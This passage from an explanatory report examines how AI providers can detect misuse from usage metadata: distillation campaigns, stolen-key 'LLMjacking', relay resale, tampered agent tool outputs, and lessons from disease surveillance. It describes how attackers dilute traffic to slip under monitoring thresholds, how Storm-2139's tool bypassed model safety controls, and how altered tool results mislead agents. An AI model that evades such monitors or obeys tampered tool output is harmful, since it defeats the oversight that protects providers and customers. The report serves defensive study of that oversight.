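Cao and colleagues do not give a detection rate for SynchroTrap because nobody knows how many campaigns it missed. The number of accounts it caught each week for likes and follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000. The researchers suspect that the operators had run short of accounts or had paused, but the operators may also have learned to avoid detection. The paper includes a formula for the largest number of accounts that could use one address without being detected. With one-hour windows over a week, that limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the protection comes from the difficulty of spreading activity out rather than from the limit.

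Many of the malicious accounts belonged to innocent people. Among the app-installation accounts that Facebook's staff classified, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners. Banning every account in a cluster would have punished these people along with the operator. Facebook instead asked users in large clusters to pass a test that is difficult for computers, and it cancelled their matching actions. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught again, partly because someone had passed the test.

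### How much of this carries over to AI

An AI provider has the same kinds of timestamps and network addresses that SynchroTrap used for logins and photo uploads. It has no equivalent of a page that receives likes, because a request to a model has no public beneficiary. The three detectors that relied on a beneficiary found about two-thirds of the accounts in Facebook's table. The login detector, the closest match for an AI service, still found more than half a million accounts, nearly all of which the other systems had missed.

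Another system, *EVILCOHORT* (2015), found accounts controlled by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) even when the accounts had posted nothing malicious. It worked on a webmail service and four social networks. This is encouraging for an overseer who can't read content. However, an honest business that runs hundreds of AI accounts from one set of servers could look like a botnet.

Chains of links can also connect a campaign to unrelated people. If a campaign account shares an address with a customer of the same reseller, and that customer resembles a colleague, step five could put all three in one cluster. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. A detector could correctly identify such a network but wrongly treat many of its users as part of the campaign.

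### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In its three cases from February 2026, Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. An overseer could notice some such accounts individually, but Anthropic says the variety of account types made it harder to see that they belonged together.

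A larger case followed in June. Anthropic told US senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). It was the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to a Reuters account of the letter (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). *Anthropic Writes To Elizabeth Warren, Tim Scott* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June and the number of exchanges as more than 28.8 million.

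That is about 640,000 exchanges a day but only 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day and 5% daily variation, 640,000 exchanges would be 0.005 standard deviations. Claude's traffic may be smaller, but the campaign's share of traffic would have to be hundreds of times larger than in this example for a three-sigma rule to flag it.

OpenAI's case was smaller and grew quickly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had risen from 4,000 to 15,000. It's unclear whether OpenAI noticed the early activity at the time or found it later in old records.

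The companies used both metadata and prompts, for different purposes:

| Campaign | Evidence from metadata | Evidence from prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, a trail to particular researchers | Interest in reasoning, grading answers and politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot (Anthropic's case) | Details that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Interest in coding, tool use and computer vision |
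| MiniMax | Timing that fitted its product plans; nearly half its traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Interest in coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Number of accounts and exchanges, and the dates | The public allegation of distillation is about purpose, which these counts cannot establish |
| OpenAI's July case | Number of users and their rapid growth | A shared "extraction pattern" |

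Metadata was most useful for linking accounts and suggesting who ran them, and much less useful for showing what they were doing. For instance, MiniMax suddenly moved to a new model, but many enthusiastic customers also switch on release day. The move becomes meaningful once other evidence has linked the accounts, because it then shows that the whole group switched at once.

In an example from Anthropic, a single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not. Metadata alone could show the volume and the coordination, but an analyst would need the prompts to see that all the requests targeted the same narrow skill.

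OpenAI's count of 16,000 probably also depended on content, since the "extraction pattern" likely describes what the prompts asked for. If so, an overseer who couldn't read the messages would not have had the number used to start the dilution calculation. The count may also leave out other messages from the same users.

A provider doesn't always need to prove distillation to close an account. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it forbids accounts opened under false pretences. If metadata shows that an account breaks either rule, Anthropic can close it whatever the prompts were for. Oversight that doesn't read prompts therefore has a larger role in controlling access than in judging how people use the model.

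### Who says who was responsible

Anthropic and OpenAI made these attributions themselves, and both compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February findings and said that industry partners had seen some of the same activity. Its post describes the kinds of evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders can't check whether an account was matched to the right researcher.

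OpenAI published less. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, and that it did not know whether all the activity was related. Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution in the company's post. OpenAI told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons. That is plausible, since publishing a detection method helps future operators avoid it, but it leaves the public without the evidence to check the attribution.

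The US government reached similar conclusions. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory lends some support to the US companies' claims, though the agencies may have relied partly on those companies' own evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale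 AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The dispute over attribution matters less for detection. If 25,000 accounts are fraudulent and act together, a provider has good reason to close them even if it doesn't know who is behind them.

### The signs that US agencies recommend

The advisory tells AI companies to look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. It singles out three signs that need no content.

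One useful statistic is the share of its subscription allowance that an account uses. If most people on a personal plan use about 5% of their allowance, an account that uses 95% every day probably serves several people or a program. The advisory says that the accused companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would raise this share.

Another sign is a new account that reaches its maximum usage immediately. Most people begin with a few questions and use the service more as they find tasks for it, while an operator with a replacement account already has work waiting. A legitimate business that switches from a rival provider may show the same pattern.

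The advisory also recommends watching for "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", meaning traffic at the rate expected of a large organisation. Such traffic is more suspicious when the account holder claims to be a student or a small start-up.

All three take little computation, and they should work well against campaigns that use accounts heavily. Moonshot's accounts on Claude, with thousands of exchanges each, might well have shown one or more of them. The 4,000 ChatGPT users in July would have shown none if four prompts were all they sent. The alleged Alibaba campaign is harder to judge because its average of 26 exchanges a day per account sounds modest, but some accounts may have handled most of the exchanges, and a single exchange can be very long.

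Operators also spread their traffic across companies so that none sees the whole campaign, and some intermediaries obscure who the user is. The agencies therefore urge model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Suppose four providers of equal size each see an increase of two standard deviations, which is too small to trigger an alarm. If their ordinary fluctuations are independent, the combined traffic is up by four standard deviations, because the total increase is four times as large as each provider's while the noise only doubles. Sharing the addresses or payment details of known offenders would probably help more than sharing counts. OpenAI says it passed information about its July case to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

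The advisory also recommends "subtly" altering responses to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. This would make false positives more harmful, because a customer who receives worse answers may never find out, while one who loses an account knows and can appeal. A company that relied on the three usage signs alone would presumably give worse answers to some of its most active honest customers.

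### What a detector gains by reading the queries

A program that reads queries can look for what a campaign's prompts have in common. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to find users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Of these activities, only generating synthetic data is likely to show up much in token counts.

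Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a more general method that needs no examples of attacks. Their detector takes a "window" of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or a whole service. A language model converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then compares the window with past queries from ordinary users, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, which the detector uses, this is:

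D = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the window has the same mixture of subjects as past traffic, D is close to zero. Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.2 to each other. A campaign's queries are more repetitive, with an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.1 to ordinary queries. If the window contains only campaign queries, D is 0.6 + 0.2 − (2 × 0.1), or 0.6.

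To decide how large D must be for an alarm, the researchers compared many batches of ordinary queries with each other and set the limit at the 95th percentile of the results. They then tried fourteen combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries from public datasets. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows, and its success against attacks depended on how much of the window they filled:

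| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows the detector caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 59.0% |

The drop at the bottom follows from the formula, because D shrinks with the square of the campaign's share when ordinary queries dilute the campaign. In the example above, D would be 0.006 at a share of 10% and 0.0015 at 5%. Of the six other methods in the comparison, only one did better at 5%. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query is from the average, and it caught 70.5% of the campaign windows at that share but also flagged 14.2% of the ordinary ones.

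This is a strong result against an attack that is difficult to detect because each query looks normal on its own. Detection may be harder on real services. Several of the ordinary datasets covered a narrow subject, such as film reviews or news, while people ask ChatGPT about nearly everything and their interests change from week to week. The detector also did worse when the attack queries made up a small share of the total and were close in meaning to the ordinary ones.

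Dilution is also a problem for detectors that read content. If OpenAI had split all of ChatGPT's traffic into random windows of 1,500 queries, only about one window in 200 would have contained even one prompt from the July campaign. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector would have raised about 5,000 false alarms a day.

The detector would do much better if metadata were used first to group accounts. Suppose a shared card or block of addresses picks out a group in which campaign prompts make up a quarter of the traffic. In the tests, the detector caught every window with that share. The prompts can then help show whether the group is a distillation campaign or, say, a school district. The group must still be large enough to fill a window of 1,500 queries, which takes 375 accounts at four prompts each.

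### Campaigns with ordinary volumes

Distillation is unusually visible because it needs a lot of data. Propaganda is harder to spot because a few people can write a day's posts for a network of fake accounts with less text than a student uses to revise for an exam.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help with a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort. The operation may have been very large, but OpenAI describes one person asking for help with documents, so a program like SynchroTrap had no group of accounts to link. Editing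 reports is also among the most common things office workers do with ChatGPT.

Fraud can look just as ordinary in metadata. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Millions of honest people polish their English in the same way, with messages of about the same length.

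Coordination is sometimes visible outside the AI service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes two sets of accounts that it connected through their behaviour on the social network X. Accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. SynchroTrap looks for this kind of match, with the quoted post as the constraint. But OpenAI also knew that one of the ChatGPT accounts had written a post that suspicious accounts on X then shared, and making that connection required knowing what ChatGPT had produced.

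A tip from another company can fill some gaps in a provider's own records. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, according to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026). The operation used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling schemes and to impersonate the police. Once a provider has one account from a tip like this, it can search for others with the same card, address or sign-up time, and so can find groups too small to stand out by themselves.

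## Can metadata show that an account, a key or an agent's data source has been compromised?

SynchroTrap compares accounts with one another, but an overseer looking for stolen accounts can compare each account with its own past. A thief usually works from a different place than the owner, with different software and at different hours, and these changes all appear in metadata. But owners also travel, buy new laptops and work late before deadlines, so the comparison works best on accounts whose owners have very regular habits.

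### A profile of each account

Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013), in *COMPA*, described a program that finds hijacked accounts on Twitter and Facebook. It needs at least ten past messages from an account and works in four steps:

1. It records several features of each past message, such as the hour and the application that sent it.
2. It counts how often each value has occurred.
3. It scores a new message on each feature, from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual).
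4. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the message if the total passes a threshold.

Suppose an account has sent 60 messages from a phone app and 40 from a website, an average of 50 per application. A new message from the phone app scores 0 because 60 is above the average. A new message from the website scores 0.6, which is 1 minus the website's 0.4 share of past messages. A message from an application the account has never used scores 1.

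A learning program set the weights, using messages that the researchers had labelled by hand.

| Feature | Weight on Twitter | Weight on Facebook | Needs content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application that sent the message | 3.3 | 2.2 | No |
| People the message addresses | 1.4 | 0.13 | On Twitter, yes |
| Websites it links to | 0.96 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Hour of day | 0.88 | 0.06 | No |
| Language | 0.58 | No effect | Yes |
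| Topic | 0.39 | Not used | Yes |
| Whether the recipient is in the same local network | Not used | 0.08 | No |

The application and the hour account for 56% of the total weight on Twitter and 63% on Facebook. The weights are only a rough guide to how useful these features are, partly because the Twitter training set had only 94 malicious messages, but they suggest that detection relied heavily on metadata.

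An AI provider could not rely on the application's name as heavily as Egele and colleagues did on Twitter. Twitter attached that name to each message itself, so an attacker could not easily fake it. In an API request, the caller supplies the user agent, so an attacker can copy the owner's. The network address is harder to imitate. Egele and colleagues did not have network addresses, but they expected them to help a platform that had them.

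The profiles alone raised too many false alarms. When COMPA checked one message from each of 64,368 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 4% of them, and the researchers found no sign of hijacking among those they inspected. They were collecting about 15 million tweets a day, so that rate would have produced about 600,000 alarms a day.

COMPA therefore flags an account only if other accounts send similar messages within the same hour and many of those messages also break their senders' profiles. In three months of 2011, it flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts as hijacked, and the researchers counted 3.6% of these as mistakes. Three months later, 76% of the flagged messages had disappeared from Twitter, compared with 18% of messages from groups that COMPA had classified as harmless. This supports the result, since owners who regain an account tend to delete what the hijacker posted. But COMPA counts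 two messages as similar if they share four consecutive words or a link, which requires access to their content. An overseer without that access would have to group accounts by shared addresses or timing instead.

Some accounts behave regularly enough to protect individually. In *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2015) checked the latest 100 messages from each of 78 companies and news organisations. COMPA flagged no messages from 28 of the accounts, including the Associated Press, but flagged 47 of the 100 from the *Guardian*. The researchers suspect that several people with different habits share the *Guardian*'s account.

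In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press Twitter account to post a false report of an explosion at the White House, which briefly wiped $136 billion off the US stock market. The hour and the language were normal for the account, but the message lacked the usual link and came from Twitter's website instead of SocialFlow, the program the agency normally used. COMPA detected this hijacking and three others, but the researchers had chosen its threshold so that it would detect all four, so these cases are not an independent test.

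AI accounts probably vary in the same way. A key that one program uses on one company server should have a narrow profile, like the Associated Press's, while a key that 50 programmers share from their homes will have a profile more like the *Guardian*'s.

### Stolen AI keys

In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for the use of AI models through stolen keys or cloud credentials, after documenting an attack on ten cloud-hosted models. Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site, reported Sysdig's estimate that an undiscovered attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

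Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) covers several months of attackers' requests to Amazon Bedrock. The attackers usually made hundreds of requests a day, but on 11 July 2024 they made 61,000 in three hours. Such a burst would stand out against almost any customer's normal usage. However, a company that normally sends 50,000 requests a day might never notice a few hundred more from an attacker.

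Some of the attackers turned off the log of prompts and responses. Bedrock customers can also have a separate activity log, CloudTrail, which records the time, network address, client software and model but no content. The attackers' command did not affect CloudTrail, which recorded it. A command to turn off logging that comes from an address the customer has never used is good evidence of a break-in. Where the prompt log stayed on, Sysdig could also see that about 95% of the prompts concerned role-play, which CloudTrail could not have shown.

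By 2026 the losses were larger. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its security business. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported an earlier victim who owed $30,000 after three hours.

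At these rates, detection should be easy. Suppose a key normally costs its owner $200 a day:

| Case | Rate of spending | Time to use up a normal day's $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's first estimate, 2024 | $46,000 a day | 6 minutes |
| Victim reported by MSSP Alert | $30,000 in three hours | 1 minute |
| Google's cases, 2026 | $100,000 a day | 3 minutes |

A rule that compared each hour's spending with past spending would have raised an alarm within the first hour in all three cases. Yet Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which attackers used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered them. At $100,000 a day, charges of that size would take about ten days to build up.

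The delay seems to come mainly from who monitors usage and when they check it. Unusual logins or a jump in consumption may be the only obvious signs of an attack, according to MSSP Alert. But many providers bill at the end of a cycle and set no default spending limit, so a customer who relies on the bill can learn of the theft weeks late. Unit 42 reports that an attacker with a privileged account can also remove the spending limit and switch off usage alerts. The provider still has its own records, but Unit 42 also reports that victims have little recourse to recover the money, so a provider may lose little by acting slowly.

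A large organisation may also have no useful baseline. Blackpanda, a company that investigates security breaches, describes a logistics group in Singapore with hundreds of cloud projects under one corporate account, too many to track fully. A theft from one project could go unnoticed in the account's total usage, so it would help to compare each project or key with its own past usage.

All these cases probably make detection by spending look more effective than it is. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's findings are based on incident response at several cloud and AI providers. Companies call in investigators after they notice something, often a huge bill, so a thief who adds 5% to a busy key's traffic is unlikely to appear in such a report. CUSUM could eventually detect a steady 5% rise on a key with very regular traffic, but on most keys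 the customer's own growth would hide it.

Several weak signs together are more useful than one alone. A jump in spending could be a product launch, and a new address could be a new office. But if a key has run on one server for a year and suddenly sends ten times as many requests from another country, with different software, the provider has good reason to call its owner. The client software can be a clue even when the volume is low. When attackers tried stolen credentials, bots using Python tools made most of the first attempts, though some people used ordinary web browsers, according to GBHackers (2025). Honest developers also commonly use Python, so its use means little unless the key has never used it before.

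The key's owner can also settle most doubtful cases, because they want the thief gone and know whether, for example, the company has opened an office in Brazil. A provider that suspects distillation can't expect the same honesty from the account holder. Asking the owner takes little effort, so a provider can tolerate more false alarms when looking for stolen keys than in most searches for misuse. Blocking the key automatically is riskier, because it might shut down an honest customer's product on its busiest day.

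As with fraudulent accounts, the provider can act on a stolen key without knowing what the thief is doing with it. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by the security company Bitsight on an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys and is sold on criminal forums. Such a tool could look much like a legitimate coding agent in metadata, but revoking the stolen key would still stop it.

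Metadata can also protect the owner of a stolen key from blame. In 2024 and 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole API keys from customers of its Azure AI service. The group built a tool called De3u to get around the models' safety controls and shared it publicly. Microsoft revoked the keys and seized internet domains, according to NHIMG, a group that studies the credentials software uses. In a case like this, a content classifier might have flagged forbidden output, but the flag would have pointed to the customer whose key was stolen. A sudden change of IP address and client software would suggest that someone else was using the key.

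### Many people behind one account

Resale services, known as relays, weaken this method because they mix the habits of many people. A relay forwards its customers' requests to an AI provider and returns the answers, so the provider sees only the relay's account and server. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people use relays for lower prices, easier payment or access to models unavailable in their region.

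Suppose a relay has 1,000 customers who each send an average of 20 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20. A thief takes over one customer's login and raises that customer's traffic to 200 requests a day. The relay sees a rise of nine standard deviations for that customer. The provider sees only the total, which rises from 20,000 to 20,180. If the customers act independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 632, so the rise is only 0.28 standard deviations. Location and working hours don't help the provider either, because all the requests come from the relay's server and arrive at all hours.

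Token counts may also be less reliable. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to official APIs and to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The researchers could not tell whether those relays had added text or only changed the count. If the relays had added text, the provider's token counts would include that text as well as the customer's.

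Other operators spread requests over many accounts, so each account can look ordinary, as in the distillation campaigns. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into unofficial APIs. It traced 1,588 routes from these projects to AI services and found code for choosing or rotating accounts on 304 (19%).

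Criminal resale combines both problems. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", which sell cheap access to many AI models and often get it from stolen credentials. Google calls similar operations "LLM Mixers" and has seen some criminals steal access and others resell it. A victim's key may therefore carry traffic from hundreds of strangers.

The same arrangement can also expose the theft. If one server suddenly uses the keys of ten unrelated companies, it is probably either a legitimate service that all ten have hired or a transfer station. Unit 42 connected large numbers of malicious requests to domains that hosted new-api, a program many transfer stations run on. Once a provider knows a transfer station's address, it can search for every other key used from it, including keys whose spending has barely changed.

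Honest relays could solve part of the problem by sending the safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends. The provider would then have a separate baseline for each person, but a transfer station has no reason to send the identifiers.

### When the agent's source has changed

When an attacker tampers with a tool or web page that an AI agent reads, the account's own habits can stay the same.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* compares how well metadata and content can be used to detect such attacks. It covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. An attacker might change what the agent sends to a tool, such as a file path, or what the tool returns, such as the result of a safety check from "true" to "false".

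The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 sessions without an attack and 3,797 with one. The attacker changed both the tool's input and its output in 82% of the attacks, only the output in 11%, and only the input in 7%.

The metadata version of the detector used three facts about each call: the tool's name, the length of its response, and a "parameter hash", which scrambles the input into a number below 10,000. A program must process the input to compute the hash, so even this version is not strictly content-blind. The content version used a small language model to convert the text of the inputs and responses into numbers that represent their meaning.

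The study tested both versions with two ways of dividing the data, and reported these AUROCs:

| Detector | New tasks in the test | Same tasks in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The content detector's best neural network had an AUROC of 0.917 on new tasks. It caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11% of innocent sessions, so most of its alarms would still be false on a service where attacks are rare. XGBoost, a program that combines many simple decision trees, did better, with an AUROC of 0.975, and wrongly flagged 7% of innocent sessions. Attacks that changed only the input were hard to detect even with access to content. In one run, the best neural network caught only 37% of them.

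How the data are divided matters because each task tends to use its own set of tools. Suppose 95 of a calendar task's 100 sessions were attacked. If some of those sessions appear in training, a detector can learn to recognise the task from its tools and call every session of it an attack. It will then do well on other sessions of the same task without having learned anything about attacks. The study prevents this by putting 70% of the tasks in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the final test, with none in more than one group. The metadata detector's AUROC then falls by 0.258 and the content detector's by 0.101.

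The lower figure applies to an agent doing a task that the overseer has never seen. But many business agents repeat the same few tasks every day. If a stock check has returned about 300 characters on a thousand mornings and now returns 9,000, the overseer could detect the change by comparing the new length with past ones. The 0.898 may partly reflect useful knowledge of this kind as well as memorised tasks, but the study does not separate the two.

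According to the study, a metadata-only detector "cannot recover this signal regardless of model sophistication". This must be true of attacks that leave every recorded field exactly as it would have been, because any detector will flag attacked and innocent sessions at the same rate and have an AUROC of 0.5. Replacing "true" with "false" almost meets this condition, since it makes the response only one character longer.

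That claim about metadata in general is broader than what the experiment tested. The detector had only three fields and judged each session separately. It did not have the time of each call, the tool's address, the size of the agent's later requests or any history for the account. The sessions came from research benchmarks, and every attack in RAS-Eval targeted the same model. The 0.640 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, so it is not a precise limit.

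Richer records don't guarantee a better result. The study describes two detectors that used OpenTelemetry traces, which record a program's activity in a standard format. One, from work on temporal attack patterns, wrongly flagged 66.7% of innocent activity. The other detected up to 98% of silent failures with 16 features. The detectors had different targets, and neither result shows how well a long history of one agent's metadata would work.

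A source's history could help most when the source rarely changes. A company could store a hash of each reference document its agent reads and raise an alarm whenever the hash changes. That would detect almost any tampering after the first hash was stored, although a program would have to process the document to compute the hash. The method would be useless for a news site that changes every few minutes, and it would miss a document that was malicious from the start.

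### Why theft leaves more evidence

A stolen key is easier to detect than a poisoned document partly because LLMjackers make money by consuming computing power, which providers measure. They can slow down to avoid an alarm, but then they have less to sell. Someone who poisons a document may need the agent to make only one bad decision, such as approving a false invoice.

Stealing a key changes who is using it, and a new user usually brings a new address, new software or a different pattern of use. A poisoned document changes the content the agent reads, while the user stays the same. The owner can recognise an unfamiliar login but may not know that a supplier's web page now contains hidden instructions.

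Someone who breaks into a chat account to read the owner's old conversations may send no requests, which leaves the login as the main evidence. If a poisoned document causes an agent that has only ever read files to email an unfamiliar address, the tool's name and the destination are enough to raise an alarm, but the email may already have been sent.

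## Can usage statistics give early warning of a new kind of misuse?

An overseer looking for stolen keys or distillation campaigns knows roughly what to expect. If nobody has yet described a kind of misuse, the overseer can only look for departures from the baseline.

How much a departure counts as evidence depends on Bayes' rule:

odds of misuse after the change = odds before × (chance of such a change with misuse ÷ chance of such a change without it)

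When API keys are stolen, a provider can use past cases to estimate how likely theft is to produce a given change in usage, and how likely the same change is without theft. For a new kind of misuse, the provider doesn't know how likely the misuse is to produce the change. The change is also often likely to happen without misuse, because model releases, school terms and television reports affect usage too.

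Public health agencies have the most experience with this problem, because they want to detect outbreaks before doctors know which disease is causing them.

### Counting symptoms before the diagnosis

A laboratory can confirm a disease only after someone has fallen ill, seen a doctor and given a sample. Syndromic surveillance uses signs that appear earlier, such as calls to a nurse helpline, complaints in emergency departments, and sales of over-the-counter medicines. A health department counts these every day in each area and raises an alarm when a count is well above its baseline.

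The review *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* describes an American study of children in which medicine sales signalled outbreaks an average of 1.7 weeks before diagnoses did. A Canadian study used moving averages and CUSUM to find two periods of high sales that matched outbreaks of gastroenteritis. But sales also rise with the seasons and when a shop cuts its prices.

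Small outbreaks are harder to detect. *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, reported that the city's systems picked up large citywide increases in common viruses such as influenza and norovirus but did not find more contained outbreaks any earlier than traditional methods. According to *Biosurveillance*, a review of the field, doctors working with laboratory technicians identified the first American cases of West Nile virus in 1999 and the anthrax attacks of 2001.

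Syndromic surveillance also uses information that someone overseeing AI without seeing content lacks, because a nurse has listened to each caller and recorded a reason such as "diarrhoea" or "stomach pain". That makes the record a derived signal. The closest equivalent of AI metadata would be a count of calls with no reason given.

### Why Google Flu Trends failed

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually reported this figure about two weeks late, and Google hoped to estimate it sooner.

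In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of flu levels was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the problem had started earlier, with Google's estimate too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google's average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple forecast based on older CDC reports and the time of year. Even three-week-old CDC data were a more accurate guide to current flu levels than Google's estimate.

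Lazer and colleagues gave two explanations. The first was "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge quantity of data could replace careful measurement. Google's developers had screened 50 million search terms for the ones that best fitted just 1,152 data points. If one unrelated term in 100,000 had fitted by chance, there would have been 500 false matches. The developers removed some odd terms by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, which is played in the flu season. The model was still "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

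The second explanation was that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led healthy people to make more flu-related searches. News coverage of flu may have added to the error, but Lazer and colleagues doubted it could explain two years of overestimates.

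Both problems could easily affect an AI provider. A detector trained on past misuse may learn the circumstances of the old cases and miss a new one that arises in different circumstances. The provider also changes its product constantly, and an update that makes a model search the web before it answers will make tool use jump on every account at once.

A forecast that combined the search data with the CDC's old reports had an average error of 0.232 percentage points, lower than that of a forecast using either source alone. But the combined forecast relied on the CDC's reports to correct its estimates. An AI provider that reads no content has no later count of confirmed misuse to correct its estimates against, except for the cases that victims, customers or other companies report.

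### A warning in the telephone records

In 2011, thousands of people in Skellefteå, a Swedish municipality of about 72,000, caught the parasite *Cryptosporidium* from their drinking water. The parasite causes diarrhoea that can last for weeks. On 19 April, months after the outbreak began, the authorities told residents to boil their water. Laboratories had rarely tested for the parasite, and norovirus was also widespread, so the extra illness did not stand out.

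Bjelkmar, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *Early outbreak detection by linking health advice line calls*, went back to the records of Sweden's national health helpline. They counted each day's calls about vomiting, diarrhoea and stomach pain, and used postcodes to divide the callers into those who got their water from the suspected treatment plant and those who didn't. Then they compared the two groups:

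1. They calculated p, the average number of calls per person per day in the *other* area, from the period 7 to 14 days earlier. Days that fell on the same day of the week counted double.
2. They multiplied p by the population of the area under examination to get the expected number of calls, E.
3. They recorded a signal if the actual number was above E + L × √(E × (1 − p)), where the square root is the standard deviation. L was 3 for a weak signal and 5 for a strong one.

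If the 28,000 people outside the plant's area make an average of 2.8 such calls a day, the 44,000 people inside it should make about 4.4, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Eleven calls from inside the area in a day would be a weak signal, and 15 would be a strong one.

The plant's area produced signals on six days in a row starting on 30 December 2010, 110 days before the authorities acted. Four of those signals were strong. The other area produced one weak signal in more than eight months. Bjelkmar and colleagues estimated from a postal survey that about 18,500 people fell ill, about 2,300 of them by the end of January.

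The saving may be somewhat smaller. The survey counted everyone with diarrhoea, and 16% of people outside the plant's area had it, so some of the cases probably had other causes. The researchers also knew which plant to examine, while an official in January 2011 would have had to consider 28. Still, comparing the whole municipality with its neighbours would have raised the alarm at about the same time, so dividing callers by water supply mainly helped to show the cause.

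Comparing two areas accounts for a shifting baseline better than comparing one area with its own past. Winter, holidays and national news affect both areas, so their effects largely cancel out. The threshold also doesn't depend on data from the area being examined, so a long outbreak there can't gradually come to look normal.

An AI provider could compare groups of customers in the same way. If use of a new model doubles in every group in the week of its release, the release is the likely cause. A doubling only among new accounts with prepaid cards would be worth investigating. But the comparison would miss a form of misuse that spread through all the groups at once.

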